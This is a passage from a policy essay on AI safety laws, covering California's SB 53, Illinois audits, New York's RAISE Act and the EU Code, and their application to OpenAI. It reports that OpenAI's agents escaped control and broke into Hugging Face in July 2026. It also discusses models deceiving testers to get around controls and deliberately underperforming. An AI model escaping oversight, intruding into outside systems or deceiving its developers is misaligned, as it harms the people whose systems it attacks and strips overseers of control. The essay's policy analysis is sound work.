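OpenAI therefore made its definition of danger legally binding but left out its most specific promises for dealing with that danger, including the safeguards at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project would find it harder to argue that the company had broken SB 53. But the legal document also omits the exit clause, so it gives OpenAI no express right to lower its protections because of a rival.

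The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where they might get around human oversight. Much of the dispute over Astra, however, concerned development before release.

The laws did add something beyond OpenAI's 2025 framework, which had left some hard-to-measure dangers, such as deliberate underperformance, for further research. The new document defines three levels of risk for loss of control, based partly on how well a model can deceive its testers. OpenAI calls most of this work exploratory and says the levels may change substantially.

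OpenAI may not be able to limit its duties by choosing which document to call its framework. SB 53 defines a framework as written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. SB 53 also bans misleading statements that a developer makes elsewhere about its management of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the Preparedness Framework requires the company to slow or stop work it cannot make safe. If OpenAI ignored that requirement, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading. No court has yet tested either argument.

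### The July intrusion and California's lawsuit

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The act's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, developers must report a serious cyberattack involving a model within five days, and the Code's duties also apply during development, before a model is released.

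In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web notes that the company had opposed an earlier, stricter bill and did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the intrusion and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful conduct in general, so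 the state could still bring SB 53 into the case. But California does not appear to have brought any case primarily under SB 53.

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since July. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

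These are allegations, and a court may reject them. The suit shows that a state can use ordinary consumer law to sue over a safety promise that isn't in any framework, without SB 53's cap on penalties. That may make companies more careful about what they say, but this suit came four months after the break-in.

### Why let developers write the plan

The best argument for these laws is that detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that only a handful of models exceeded when the law passed. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. A list of required safeguards would probably go out of date just as quickly. Developers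 can update their own safeguards without waiting for a legislature to amend a law, as OpenAI did when it began monitoring all its tool-using reinforcement learning in August 2026.

Developers know things about their systems that officials do not, such as which tests a model has learned to recognise. A public plan also gives outsiders something specific to check. The Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had written down what it would do.

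The main argument against these laws is that they reward vague plans. Suppose Acme promises that its filter will stop 99 of every 100 test attacks, while a rival promises "appropriate filters". Acme's filter stops 97 and the rival's stops 90. Acme has broken its framework and faces a penalty, but the rival, whose product is less safe, has probably complied. Acme then has a reason to switch to the rival's wording next year.

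OpenAI's legal document is consistent with this worry. The company designed it to meet "baseline" requirements, and its lawyers oversee updates. One company's document cannot show that the law caused the omissions, since OpenAI may have wanted to keep legal compliance separate from research that changes quickly. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to comply with SB 53, even though he said it requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

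The other danger is that a developer complies only on paper. It can publish a good plan, hold the required reviews and still give its testers too little time to find problems. The state would see a summary of the results, which may look the same whether the testers worked for a day or a month.

### Audits in Illinois and New York's stricter rules

Illinois's SB 315 partly addresses the problem of paper compliance by requiring annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could have examined which safeguards OpenAI had in place for GPT-5.3-Codex and how it tested the model's ability to work alone, whereas outsiders could only argue over published documents. But a yearly audit may examine a model months after its release, when a newer one has already replaced it.

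California's legislature has also passed two bills that would help build a supply of auditors. Lehane says SB 813 would provide a way to designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for auditors. Without such rules, a developer may choose an auditor it does other business with, as Anthropic did when it named Accenture as an embedded evaluator.

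New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that a new state office would oversee developers, who would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most critical incidents. The staff of a permanent office could learn to recognise a weak plan, whereas California's Attorney General has to handle AI cases alongside many others.

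All three state laws could lose much of their effect if Congress replaced them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules that include shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Such standards would go beyond SB 53, which lets each company set its own.

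Audits do less about weak frameworks, because an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can't object if that framework requires very little. The EU Code addresses this more directly by requiring a framework to be "state-of-the-art" and its criteria to be appropriate. Officials then need enough expertise to argue with the developer. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, or roughly 7 to 20 for each of the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind. They also urged the Commission to pay technical staff significantly more than usual and hire them much faster, as the UK AI Security Institute does.
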